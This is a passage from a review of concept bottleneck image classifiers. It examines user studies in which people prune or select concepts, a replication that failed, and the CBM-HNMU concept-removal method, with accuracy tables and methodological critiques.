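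The hybrid improved less. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected this because the second predictor may still detect the dog from the embedding after the concept is removed.

### Thirty volunteers and ten concepts

In practice, users are not told which concept is spurious, so the user study tested whether people could find such concepts themselves. It had nine scenarios, again with five classes each, and 30 volunteers from a target audience of machine-learning practitioners and researchers completed all nine. In one scenario, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, but none of the test photographs did.

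Participants were not told about the cat. They saw the names of the five classes, with the class of interest marked, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. These concepts came from ConceptNet and CLIP. The researchers asked participants to remove concepts that might keep the model from working well in the real world, and suggested removing those that seemed completely unrelated to the class. On average, participants removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34.3 seconds.

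The researchers compared these edits with fine-tuning, random pruning and a greedy oracle. Random pruning and the oracle each removed as many concepts as the participant had. At each step, the oracle removed the concept whose removal most improved accuracy on data from the test setting. In the table, the "shifted class" is the class of interest. The figures for the other four classes and for all five are for the concept model and follow from the scenario results in the appendix.

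| | Shifted class | Shifted class, hybrid model | Other four classes | All five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0% | 64.2% | 84.8% | 80.3% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% | 84.7% | 79.9% |
| Participants | 71.9% | 73.6% | 84.8% | 82.2% |
| Greedy oracle | 74.0% | 76.6% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 85.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% |

On the shifted class, participants' edits to the concept model achieved 83% of the greedy oracle's gain and 49% of the gain from fine-tuning. For the hybrid, the shares were 76% and 42%. Participants' edits improved the hybrid by 9.4 points and the concept model by 9.9, so the hybrid's second route to the label did much less harm here than in the controlled test.

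All 30 participants improved accuracy on average across the nine scenarios, so a few unusually skilled people can't account for the result. But only eight improved it in every scenario, and four improved it in fewer than six scenarios. For a practitioner editing a single model, the average hides the risk that the edit will do nothing or make the model worse.

### The gain varied widely between scenarios

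The appendix also shows how uneven the improvement was. The first column lists each shifted class, followed in brackets by the object that appeared with it in training. The figures are for the concept model.

| Scenario | Unedited | Random | Participants | Greedy oracle | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard (cat) | 52.0% | 41.2% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Car (snow) | 62.0% | 65.1% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
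| Bed (cat) | 70.0% | 67.7% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Bed (dog) | 72.0% | 64.7% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Couch (cat) | 68.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Pillow (clock) | 74.0% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Fork (tomato) | 60.0% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 96.0% |
| Television (fireplace) | 42.0% | 42.8% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Painting (lamp) | 58.0% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |

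Participants beat random pruning in all nine scenarios. The keyboard scenario accounts for 30% of the total gain, and without it the average gain falls from 9.9 to 7.9 points.

In the television scenario, participants gained only 3.9 points and the greedy oracle only 6.3, while fine-tuning gained 46. Removing concepts from the ten on the screen could evidently help only a little. One possible reason is that ConceptNet supplied concepts for the five class names only. The keyboard model also had to recognise birds, so its list could include animal terms that respond to a cat. The television model had to recognise buses, cats, computers and snowboards, none of which has an obvious link to a fireplace. If a spurious object has no concept of its own, a person can remove it only through another concept that responds to it. This doesn't explain every scenario, since participants did well in the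 car scenario even though none of its classes suggests snow.

For the couches, the participants' choice of concepts limited the improvement. They gained 7.1 points, while the greedy oracle gained 20.2 by removing the same number of concepts. A much better selection was therefore available on the screen, but most participants didn't find it.

In three other scenarios (cars, pillows and beds with cats), the participants did better on average than the greedy oracle. The oracle can be beaten because it removes one concept at a time without revisiting earlier choices. A photograph may need two removals before its label changes, and then neither looks useful by itself. Fine-tuning isn't an upper limit either, since on paintings and pillows it left the shifted class less accurate than before. The shares of 83% and 49% therefore compare the participants with two strong but beatable methods, not with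 the best possible result.

### What happened to the other classes

The headline results cover only the shifted class, so they don't show whether the edits harmed the other classes, as rescaling did with the bed in the invented example. The accuracies for all five classes in the appendix make it possible to check. Because each class had 50 test photographs, the average accuracy for the other four can be found by multiplying the overall accuracy by five, subtracting the shifted class's accuracy, and dividing the result by four.

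By this calculation, the participants' edits barely changed accuracy on the other classes. The largest loss in any scenario was half a percentage point, or one photograph in 200, and overall accuracy rose in all nine scenarios. In the hybrid, accuracy on the other classes fell by about half a point on average. Its painting scenario was the one clear failure, because the participants' edits did not improve accuracy on paintings and lowered it by almost one point on the other classes.

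Fine-tuning harmed the other classes much more. It raised the shifted class by 20.4 points but lowered the other four by 5.6 on average, and by 20 in the scenario with beds and cats. Over all five classes, fine-tuning was slightly worse than leaving the model alone, while the participants came within about 0.1 points of the greedy oracle. The participants' results therefore look better when the whole classifier matters than they do in the headline comparison.

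Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not report how the edited models performed on photographs like those in training. A model that no longer uses the cat may do worse on keyboards with a cat next to them, and a model in use could be given keyboard photographs with and without cats.

### The missing comparison with a competent rule

The greedy oracle and fine-tuning both used data from the test setting, so random pruning is the only automatic method in the study that did not. The result shows that these participants chose much better than chance, but not that they chose better than a sensible rule would have if given the same names of five classes and ten concepts.

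Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test such a rule, although the model already had what one would need. Each concept was on the list because ConceptNet linked it to one of the five classes, so a rule could have removed from "keyboard" every concept that was listed only because of its link to "bird" or "bus". Another rule could have used CLIP to compare each concept's name with the class name and removed the least similar concepts. Neither would have needed any photographs, and both would have applied much the same advice that the participants were given. If a rule like this also reached about 72%, the useful information would be in the concept names, and a person would be one of several ways to use it. If it fell well short, that would be good evidence that people add something, presumably their knowledge of which things belong together.

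Participants also didn't have to work out which class was unreliable, because the researchers had marked it. Every model had a real fault, so the study didn't test whether people would leave a sound model alone. Removing a few concepts can do a lot of damage, since random pruning lowered the score for keyboards by 10.8 points.

How much the participants understood is also uncertain. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* cites the pruning study as evidence that concept explanations help people understand a model's bias. It describes participants as choosing on the basis of input samples and model predictions, but the display that Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe included neither. Someone could choose good edits for the keyboards by crossing out every concept that sounds like part of an animal, without diagnosing the bias or suspecting that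 there were cats in the training photographs.

### A replication in which every removal did harm

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024) checked three claims about post-hoc models. They generally confirmed that the models keep most of the original network's performance and don't need a labelled concept dataset, but they could not reproduce the claim that people can improve the models by editing them.

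In their controlled test, pruning had practically no effect. Midavaine and colleagues report an accuracy of 86.37% for the unedited model, 86.39% after pruning and 86.38% after pruning with rescaling. Their user study went further in the wrong direction:

| | Original study (2022) | Replication (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Participants | 71.9% | 73.3% |
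| Greedy oracle | 74.0% | 74.7% |

Participants took about as long as before, 36.6 seconds, but their edits lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, slightly more than random pruning did.

The replication is weak evidence about how well people choose concepts, because even the greedy oracle, which picks the most helpful removal at each step, lost 7.5 points. If it had to match the participants' number of removals, as in the original study, it could not stop when there was nothing left to gain. Most of the available removals must have harmed these models, and only 1.4 points separate the best way of choosing from the worst. The results are better evidence that pruning itself doesn't reliably repair a model.

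The two studies' models clearly differed before editing. In the controlled test, the replication's unedited model was already more accurate than the original study's model was after fine-tuning, so editing had much less room to improve it. The replication may have had a weaker distribution shift, or its figures may cover all five classes instead of only the shifted one. The second possibility would explain the high starting accuracy, since the original models also averaged 80.3% over all classes, but it wouldn't explain the harm, because the original participants raised that average in every scenario.

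Midavaine and colleagues mention missing details and missing code among the problems they met. In the original paper, the backbone for the controlled test is ResNet50 in the main text but the smaller ResNet18 in the appendix. For the user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled the remaining weights, although rescaling raised the gain from three points to nine in the controlled test. Anyone repeating the work has to guess at these choices, and a wrong guess could change the result.

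The replication is hard to check as well. According to its code page, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the script for the controlled edits runs six scenarios with one random seed, while the original had ten. The team could not publish its user-study data because of European data-protection law, so outsiders can't see which concepts the participants removed. On their own code page, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the replication as "very detailed" but don't explain why its results differ.

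When Midavaine and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture a concept responded to, the map highlighted the entire object instead of the specific part. This is another problem for anyone who chooses concepts by name, because a participant who removes "whiskers" may be removing the model's response to the whole cat. That would help if the cat is spurious, and it would explain how removing concepts from a list without the word "cat" could still help. But a removal that looks harmless could also delete something the model needs to recognize the class.

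The two user studies differ most in whether there was anything to fix, which a practitioner can't tell from ten concept names. With some labelled photographs from the place where the model will be used, a practitioner could compare accuracy before and after an edit and decide whether to keep it. The participants in the 2022 study couldn't check their edits this way.

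## Crowdworkers pick the relevant features of a bird

The practitioners in the pruning study crossed out concepts that seemed out of place. People can instead pick the few concepts a model should use. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) had 30 crowdworkers do this for photographs of birds. The model identified the birds less accurately from the crowdworkers' concepts than from randomly chosen ones.

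People can't work through long lists of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) concludes from human studies that explanations become much less useful in practice once they contain more than 32 concepts. The usual bird model has 112. Barker and colleagues reduced these to 28 by treating each group of related concepts as one, so "wing colour" is a single concept with several possible values. They then looked for a way to predict the species from only a few of the 28.

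### A model that accepts any set of concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck model expects a value for every concept. Setting the unwanted ones to zero doesn't solve this, because zero already means that the concept is absent. Barker and colleagues therefore add a mask m, a list with a 1 for each concept in use and a 0 for each of the others. The label predictor receives the concept values multiplied by the mask, followed by the mask itself:

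c̃ = [c × m, m]

Suppose the model estimates 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for three concepts, and a user wants only the first and third. The mask is 1, 0, 1, and the predictor receives 0.2, 0, 0.9, 1, 0, 1. The fifth number is 0 because the second concept is not in use. If that concept were in use but absent from the picture, the fifth number would be 1.

The predictor, a small neural network, has to learn to work with any mask. For each batch of training photographs, Barker and colleagues drew a number from 1 to 28, picked that many concepts at random and masked the rest. There are about 268 million possible sets, so most never appear in training, but a user can still add or drop a concept without retraining the model.

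People may also want to mask a concept for reasons other than accuracy. Barker and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a model from considering a person's sex. The mask removes that concept's value, but they caution that other concepts may be correlated with it, so some of the bias can remain.

### One step of backward elimination

To choose concepts automatically, an algorithm needs a measure of how useful a set of concepts is. Barker and colleagues start from mutual information, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), which measures how much knowing the concepts C reduces uncertainty about the label Y. H(Y) is the same for every set, so the best set leaves the least uncertainty, H(Y|C). They estimate H(Y|C) from the entropy of the model's prediction, which works well only if the model's probabilities are about right.

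There are 376,740 ways to choose six concepts out of 28, too many to try for every photograph. Backward elimination instead starts with all 28 concepts, runs the predictor once without each of them, and drops the concept whose absence leaves the prediction most certain. It repeats this until six concepts remain, which takes 22 rounds and 385 runs of the predictor.

The table shows one round for an invented photograph of a red-winged blackbird. Four concepts are left, and the only other candidate is a crow.

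| Concept left out | Probability of blackbird | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.47 |
| Wing colour | 60% | 0.97 |
| Bill shape | 80% | 0.72 |
| Belly colour | 89% | 0.50 |
| Size | 93% | 0.37 |

The algorithm drops size, because the prediction is most certain without it. Dropping belly colour would also lose little information, since wing colour already provides most of the same information. A rule that scored each concept separately could keep both colours, because each is informative by itself.

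The algorithm discards size first because only size favoured the crow. That helps if the model misjudged the bird's size. But if the bird really were a crow, the algorithm would still discard size, the only evidence for the right answer. The mathematical argument concerns uncertainty averaged over many photographs, while the algorithm minimises uncertainty for one photograph at a time, and a prediction can be very certain and wrong.

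### Nine hundred selections

Barker and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and gave each 30 photographs drawn at random from the test set. The screen showed a photograph, 28 boxes to tick and the question "Which concepts are relevant for predicting the species of bird from this image?" Participants could tick as many boxes as they liked. They earned $8 an hour, or up to $9 with a bonus meant to encourage careful choices. Their 900 selections form a public dataset called CUB-Sel.

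The number of ticked concepts varied widely between people and between photographs. For one photograph in the paper, three participants chose three, four and eight concepts, and only bill shape appears in all three selections. When several people labelled the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average.

The paper treats this variation as evidence that people have individual preferences, which would be a reason to let them customise the model. The variation could also arise because people choose inconsistently. If the figure counts every concept that only one of the two people ticked, two people who each ticked six boxes at random would differ by 2 × 6 × 22/28 = 9.4 concepts on average. Showing participants some photographs twice would have measured how consistent their choices were.

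Participants often ticked shape and bill length, which backward elimination seldom kept. They rarely ticked the colour under the tail or the colour of the nape (the back of the neck), and some said they had trouble understanding these concepts. Barker and colleagues think people prefer general concepts that are easy to understand without knowing much about birds. The layout of the screen may also have contributed, since the published picture of it shows shape and bill length as the second and third boxes, and the colours under the tail and on the nape as the 23rd and 24th.

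### Less accurate than a random draw

Barker and colleagues scored each selection by masking every concept the participant had left unticked and letting the model predict the species. They call the model's resulting accuracy "human accuracy", although the participants did not identify any birds. The table gives the 2023 results, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Concepts used | Participants | Random | Forward selection | Backward elimination |
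|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% ± 0 | 4.4% ± 4 | 16.1% ± 1 | 22.4% ± 1 |
| 3 | 18.9% ± 6 | 26.9% ± 7 | 46.4% ± 1 | 71.1% ± 0.7 |
| 6 | 42.7% ± 2 | 55.5% ± 6 | 62.6% ± 1 | 75.5% ± 1 |
| 12 | 53.0% ± 0.7 | 71.3% ± 2 | 65.7% ± 0.5 | 75.8% ± 2 |

With all 28 concepts, the model was right 75.3% of the time. The paper's text gives 76.1% for six concepts chosen by backward elimination, slightly more than its table does. Both figures are close to 75.3%, so they show that six well-chosen concepts do about as well as all 28 but are weak evidence that they do better. Backward elimination also worked on photographs of celebrities in 2023, where 10 of 40 concepts gave 63.3% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for all 40.

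The participants' selections did worse than random ones at every size. With one and three concepts, the differences of 4 and 8 points are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they could be due to chance. With six and twelve concepts, the differences are 13 and 18 points, which are hard to explain by that variation.

However, participants chose how many boxes to tick, so each row covers a different mix of people and photographs, which the standard deviations don't reflect. Someone who ticks a single box may be in a hurry, or may be looking at a bird with one very striking feature. Barker and colleagues don't say whether they scored the random selections on the same photographs as the human ones. CUB-Sel is public, so other researchers could check how much this matters by drawing a random set of the same size for each of the 900 selections.

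Forward selection, the reverse of backward elimination, also did worse than chance, as people did. It starts with no concepts and adds whichever one makes the prediction most certain. With twelve concepts, it was almost six points less accurate than random selection, even though it could query the model as often as it needed. One likely reason is that it makes its first choices when the model has only one or two concepts and is often wrong. It keeps those choices and may go on adding concepts that support a wrong prediction.

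### What the participants could have known

Barker and colleagues conclude that people struggle to identify the most informative concepts. But how informative a concept is depends on the species being compared. Wing colour helps separate a blackbird from a cardinal, but not two species with wings of the same colour. Participants in the pruning study saw the names of the five classes, whereas participants in this study saw one bird without a list of the other 199 possible species.

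An expert could have supplied some of those alternatives from memory. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't necessarily experts and that experts might choose differently. But expertise has limits on this task. Wah, Branson and colleagues point out in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that the collection includes species, many of them sparrows, that even experienced birdwatchers can hardly tell apart.

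The participants' task also differed from the algorithm's. Someone who ticks wing colour, back colour and upperparts colour has named three relevant concepts, but the third adds little to the first two. Nobody told the participants to avoid such overlap or to choose concepts that would help a model.

Some concepts may be useful to the model even when a person would sensibly ignore them. Because its labels apply to whole species, the model estimates a nape colour even for a bird photographed from the front. Participants who couldn't see the nape had good reason to leave that box empty. The model's estimates may also contain concept leakage, which nobody could guess from the concept names on the screen.

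Backward elimination, by contrast, had the values of all 28 concepts and the model's prediction for each set it tried. The algorithm had to examine all 28 to find the six that were enough for that photograph, so its result doesn't mean that six concepts were all the information anyone needed.

These differences help explain why people did so much worse than backward elimination, but not fully why they did worse than random selection, which used no information about birds or the model. The participants' preferences must have led them to avoid concepts that the model relied on, unless the photographs differed too much for a fair comparison. Sixteen of the 28 concepts are colours, so a random set of six contains three or four colours on average, from different parts of the bird. A set built around size, shape and bill length contains fewer. The experiment supports the conclusion that non-experts'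 views of which concepts are relevant are a poor guide to what this model can use. It provides much weaker evidence about whether they can recognise what distinguishes one bird from another, because they never had to identify a bird.

A list that suits the model may also be hard for a person to correct. In a separate test in 2023, Barker and colleagues had an oracle correct the model's concepts and found that each correction raised accuracy more when the model used fewer concepts. After a few corrections, models using small sets of concepts became more accurate than the model using the full set. But the oracle knew every bird's nape colour, while some participants didn't understand the term. If backward elimination keeps nape colour and drops bill length, the model may be more accurate before anyone corrects it but harder for a non-expert to improve.

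Barker and colleagues think letting people change the algorithm's selection would probably lower accuracy, and they describe a trade-off between accuracy and the effort of understanding and correcting concepts. They propose having the algorithm select concepts first and experts then adjust them, but they left testing this to later experiments. A simpler change would be to explain the unfamiliar terms with a labelled drawing of a bird. If participants then chose nape colour more often and accuracy rose, unfamiliar vocabulary would explain part of their poor result.

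### Who chose the customary 112 concepts

A more recent paper, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), appears to compare algorithms with people on the same birds. It develops selection algorithms mainly for programs that play games or control simulated systems, but also tests them on the bird collection. It starts from all 312 of the collection's yes-or-no concepts, such as "has blue wings", and compares the algorithms' selections with the 112 that most researchers use, which it describes as manually selected. With only 80 concepts, the algorithms came within 0.6% of the performance of the 112. When allowed 112 concepts, three of the methods chose exactly those 112.

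The match is less impressive because experts didn't pick the 112 concepts one by one. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues explain that they took a majority vote within each species, then kept every concept present in at least 10 of the 200 species, which left 112. They filtered the knee concepts similarly, dropping 8 of 18 because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays.

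People did shape the set at other points. According to Wah and colleagues, the 312 concepts and their 28 groups come from an online tool for identifying birds, so someone had already decided which features were worth describing. Crowdworkers supplied the labels, and Koh and colleagues chose the threshold of 10 species. But a filter reduced the 312 concepts to 112, without anyone judging how useful each one was. Short descriptions can give the impression that people picked the concepts. For example, the documentation for *torch_concepts.data.CUBDataset* in the PyTorch Concepts software library says only that Koh and colleagues "selected" them.

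The filter also explains much of the exact match. One of the three methods takes the concepts with the highest variance. If a concept is present in a share p of the photographs, its variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a concept found in 10 of 200 equally common species and 0.043 for one found in 9. Ranking by variance therefore puts every concept that passed the filter above every concept that failed it, except any present in more than 190 species. With species-wide labels, this method would select almost the same 112 concepts whether or not they were the best at predicting the species. Raman and colleagues instead attribute the match to the highest-variance concepts also being the best predictors.

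The other two methods look for concepts that separate pairs of photographs with different labels, so they are less bound to agree with the filter. But they also favour common concepts, because a concept found in 10 species separates 1,900 of the 19,900 pairs of species, while one found in a single species separates only 199. The 2026 result is good evidence that the usual set contains more concepts than the model needs. It shows very little about how human and automatic selection compare, because a rule made both selections.

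The same filter may have put the crowdworkers in the 2023 study at a disadvantage, because Barker and colleagues used the 112 concepts that passed it. People often first notice a feature that only a few species share, such as a pelican's bill. If fewer than 10 species in the collection have that bill shape, the filter removed it from the values covered by "bill shape" on the participant's screen. A participant who ticked "bill shape" for a pelican would then have chosen a good way to recognise the bird, but the model could not have used it.

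## Volunteers rate the concepts an algorithm removed

In the bird study, people picked concepts, and the model's accuracy showed how useful their choices were. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead had 30 people rate concepts that an algorithm had removed. The algorithm, CBM-HNMU, looks for concepts that cause an image classifier to make mistakes and removes them. The classifier became more accurate, but it also improved when the researchers removed concepts at random.

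### Editing a copy to retrain the original

Pruning a concept model leaves the user with a concept model, which is often less accurate than an ordinary network. On the CUB birds, Xiong and colleagues measured 62.4% for an ordinary network and 54.5% for a concept bottleneck model built on the same kind of network. They therefore edit a temporary concept model and use its predictions to retrain the original network:

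1. They run the network on labelled validation photographs, count how often it mistakes each class for another, and keep the classes it confuses most.
2. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo writes a list of concepts for the dataset. A method called CRAFT extracts the parts of each photograph that the network's hidden layer responds to, and CLIP measures how well each concept's wording matches those parts. The average match is the concept's value.
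3. They train a linear concept model to imitate the network's outputs for the confused classes.
4. The algorithm scores the concepts and sets the weights of the most harmful ones to zero, separately for each class.
5. They train the original network to reproduce the edited model's predictions for the confused classes and its own earlier predictions for all the others.

The last step keeps the total probability of the confused classes the same as in the original network, so the edit only moves probability among those classes.

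### How the algorithm scores harm

A concept can contribute to a mistake by lowering the score of the true class or by raising the score of a wrong one. CBM-HNMU has a formula for each case, where Sⱼ is the value of concept j in a photograph, wⱼ is its weight for a class, and P is the concept model's output for that class.

- Lowering the true class: nTⱼ = −Sⱼ × wⱼ × ∂P/∂wⱼ, using the weight and output of the true class.
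- Raising the wrong class: pFⱼ = Sⱼ × wⱼ × ∂P/∂wⱼ, using the weight and output of the class that the model wrongly predicts. The algorithm computes this only for misclassified photographs.

Because the concept model is linear, ∂P/∂wⱼ is Sⱼ, so nT and pF reduce to −Sⱼ²wⱼ and Sⱼ²wⱼ. A concept that matches the photograph well gets a high nT if its weight for the true class is negative, and a high pF if its weight for the wrong class is positive. The algorithm adds up each score over all validation photographs. For each confused class, it then removes the concepts with the highest positive totals, half of them by nT and half by pF.

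These totals don't count the images that a concept helps the model classify correctly. In the toy model of blackbirds and crows, the crow's score is 2 × black body, and the model mistakes a shadowed blackbird with a body value of 0.9 for a crow. For the crow class, "black body" then has a pF of 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. No other concept has a positive score, so the algorithm would remove this one. The crow's score would then be zero on every photograph, and the model would label every crow a blackbird. A real class has many more concepts, but the one with the highest pF may also be the one most necessary for recognizing the class.

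The number of removed concepts therefore matters. Xiong and colleagues recommend a maximum of between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset, and used whichever number worked best in several experiments. They don't say whether they chose it using validation or test photographs. If they used the test photographs, the reported gains are probably a little too high, because the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

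### Random removal helped too

The method improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of network and dataset that Xiong and colleagues tested, by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The largest gain was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56%, for the network NFResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Eight of the gains were below half a point.

For six combinations, the researchers also ran the procedure with randomly chosen concepts. The table shows the accuracies on Flower-102 (102 kinds of flower), CUB (birds) and FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models).

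| Network and dataset | Original | Random removal | Algorithm's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

The algorithm's choices did better than random ones in all six cases, by 0.42 points on average. But random removal, which Xiong and colleagues describe as performing poorly, also did better than the original network in all six, by an average of 0.30 points. Random removal therefore achieved about two-fifths of the algorithm's average gain of 0.72 points over the original network. For ViT-Small, the share was three-quarters on birds and less than a tenth on aircraft.

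Much of the algorithm's advantage comes from that aircraft result. Over the other five comparisons, the advantage averages 0.31 points. On the birds, it was 0.16 points for both networks, or fewer than two photographs in a thousand. Xiong and colleagues give standard deviations for the algorithm's results but not for the random ones, and they don't report how many random selections they tried. The advantage is consistent enough to suggest that the algorithm's scores contain some useful information, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

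Random removal probably helped because the retraining itself helps. The network gets ten more passes over photographs outside its original training set, and many of its training targets are its own earlier predictions. Training a network on the predictions of another with the same design is called self-distillation, and *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that it raises accuracy even when the network supplying the predictions is already strong. The concept model also adds information from CLIP, no matter which concepts remain.

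The corrected flower photographs support the same conclusion. Retraining corrected 144 mistakes across three networks, and in 52 of them neither the true label nor the original prediction was one of the confused classes. The algorithm had not changed any concept weights for the classes in these 52 mistakes, so the corrections must have come from a more general change in the network.

The concept model that supplied the new targets was sometimes less accurate than the network it helped to retrain. For ViT-Small on flowers, Xiong and colleagues report that editing raised the concept model's accuracy from 80.1% to 80.3%, while the network's accuracy was 97.2% before retraining. If these figures cover the same photographs, the network can't have improved simply by copying a more accurate model.

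A control run with every step except the removal would separate these effects, but the published tables don't include one. If the network still improved by about 0.30 points, that would mean random removal has no effect, and the 0.42 points are a fair estimate of what the algorithm's choices add. If it improved more, that would mean random removal does some harm, and part of the algorithm's advantage comes from avoiding that harm.

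There is some evidence that the edits reached the network's internal processing. In one example, the network mistook a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the algorithm removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". After retraining, the network labelled the flower correctly, and the estimated importance of the flower's centre to its decision fell from 0.11 to 0.05. But Xiong and colleagues drew their examples only from photographs whose labels retraining had corrected, so the examples don't show how often the same change occurs without correcting the label, or whether random removal also produces it.

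### Thirty people rate the removed concepts

Xiong and colleagues ran the user study to show that the algorithm removes concepts that people also find misleading. For each pair of confused classes in the flower, bird and aircraft test sets, they sorted the photographs into ten groups of similar images and kept one from each. Thirty paid volunteers without expert knowledge looked at each photograph with a removed concept. They rated the concept as a cue to the true class, as a cue to the false class, and as a related cue that both classes share.

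The mean rating for all three was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings for the true and the false class were nearly identical. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the algorithm targets "exactly the visual hints that mislead both the network and human observers".

The ratings don't support this. The volunteers did not have to name a flower or a bird, so the study did not measure whether anything misled them. Someone who rates a cue as shared by both classes has noticed that it can't be used to tell them apart, and is less likely to be misled by it.

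The word "exactly" also implies that the removed concepts differ from the ones the algorithm kept, but the volunteers, as reported, rated only removed concepts. The network confuses the classes because they look alike, so many of the concepts on the list would fit both. If volunteers had also seen a concept the algorithm kept, such as "oval petals", they might have given it the same ratings. The study would then show only that the classes are similar, which the researchers knew when they selected them.

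Research on individual neurons in neural networks has a similar problem. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), researchers commonly show raters the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether a proposed description fits them. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and someone describes it as an "animal" neuron. The description fits every image the raters see, and only pictures of other animals would reveal the mistake. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) calls this method flawed and instead measures how closely the description matches the neuron's activity across all images.

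A rating of 0.5 is also not a safe dividing line between agreement and disagreement, because people tend to accept what they see in such studies. In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw a classifier's predictions with visual explanations found 55.2% of the wrong predictions convincing with one kind of explanation and 64.4% with another. Volunteers who are inclined to agree could rate almost any plausible concept above 0.5.

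The near-identical ratings for the true and the false class are also hard to interpret. They would arise whether every removed concept fitted both classes equally or half of the concepts fitted one class better and half the other. Even a concept that fits both classes equally well causes mistakes only if its weights for the two classes differ, and the volunteers did not know the weights.

### The name and what the algorithm removed

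Another difficulty is that the volunteers judged a phrase, while the algorithm removed a number that may have little to do with that phrase. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts of linear models with random strings of letters, and the models still reached over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday photographs. When both steps of a concept model are linear, they combine into one linear calculation on the image's embedding, and training can find suitable weights whatever the concepts are called. The temporary model in CBM-HNMU is linear in this way.

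Some of the removed concepts make no sense if read literally. Xiong and colleagues list "black webbed foot" for a shiny cowbird that the network mistook for a crow, although neither bird has webbed feet. A concept that mentions a spadix, the fleshy spike of plants such as the arum, fits neither sword lilies nor bougainvilleas. For two species of tern, the removed concept was "a duck with a long, thin bill". A volunteer who reads this strictly would reject it as a cue to either tern, while one who looks only for a thin bill would accept it for both. Their ratings would differ even if they agreed about the birds. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can produce unsuitable concepts and suggest that people check the list, which would be sensible to do before removing any concepts.

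*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports an experiment on a linear model for CIFAR-10. The researchers set the contributions of 13 concepts to zero because the concepts were clearly irrelevant to their classes, and accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. Removing a concept could therefore reduce accuracy even when people correctly judge that its name has nothing to do with the class.

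### A study that could have tested the claim

The smallest fix would be to mix the removed concepts with retained ones without telling the volunteers which are which. The retained concepts should match the photographs about as well as the removed ones and have weights of similar size. Otherwise, the retained concepts might seem less misleading only because they describe something that isn't in the picture. If the claim is right, volunteers would rate the removed concepts as more misleading than the retained ones.

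A task with a right answer would be better than a rating. *CRAFT* (2022) reports a test of the method CBM-HNMU uses to find image parts, in which 73 participants had to spot the one image that did not belong to the same concept as the rest. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used the same kind of task with four text examples, alongside ratings from 1 to 5. For CBM-HNMU, volunteers could see three retained concepts and one removed concept and pick the one most likely to cause a mix-up between the two classes. Their scores could be compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so researchers would not have to decide what a rating of 0.5 means.

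To test whether a cue misleads people, researchers have to give them a task they can get wrong. Xiong and colleagues already had suitable images from a separate experiment, in which they covered the centres of seven misclassified sword lilies and compared the network's predictions before and after. Researchers could ask volunteers to classify the same flowers with the centre visible, with the centre covered, and with another part of the same size covered. If covering the centre made people more accurate and covering the other part didn't, the centre would be misleading them.

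Control conditions like these can change a study's conclusion. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had people estimate ages from photographs with a model's help, and showed some of them randomly generated explanations. None of the explanations, whether good, faulty or random, significantly changed participants' accuracy or their trust in the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) had 1,150 participants, including one group that saw no explanations and another that saw uninformative ones. However, *Two4Two* (2021) observes that many machine learning studies with human participants have no baseline.

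Better ratings would still not show whether people choose concepts better than the algorithm does. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants preferred one style of explanation when predicting an AI system's answers and another when making the decisions themselves. Judging a selection may likewise require different skills from making one.

CBM-HNMU would be well suited to a direct comparison between people and the algorithm, because a person could take over the fourth step. Volunteers would see the photographs that the network had confused, with their true labels, and cross out as many concepts as the algorithm removes. Researchers would then retrain the network in the same way for both selections and compare accuracy on new photographs, with random removal and no removal as baselines. The experiment would also compare people with a competent rule, which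 the pruning study did not do.

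## Human answers that are uncertain or wrong

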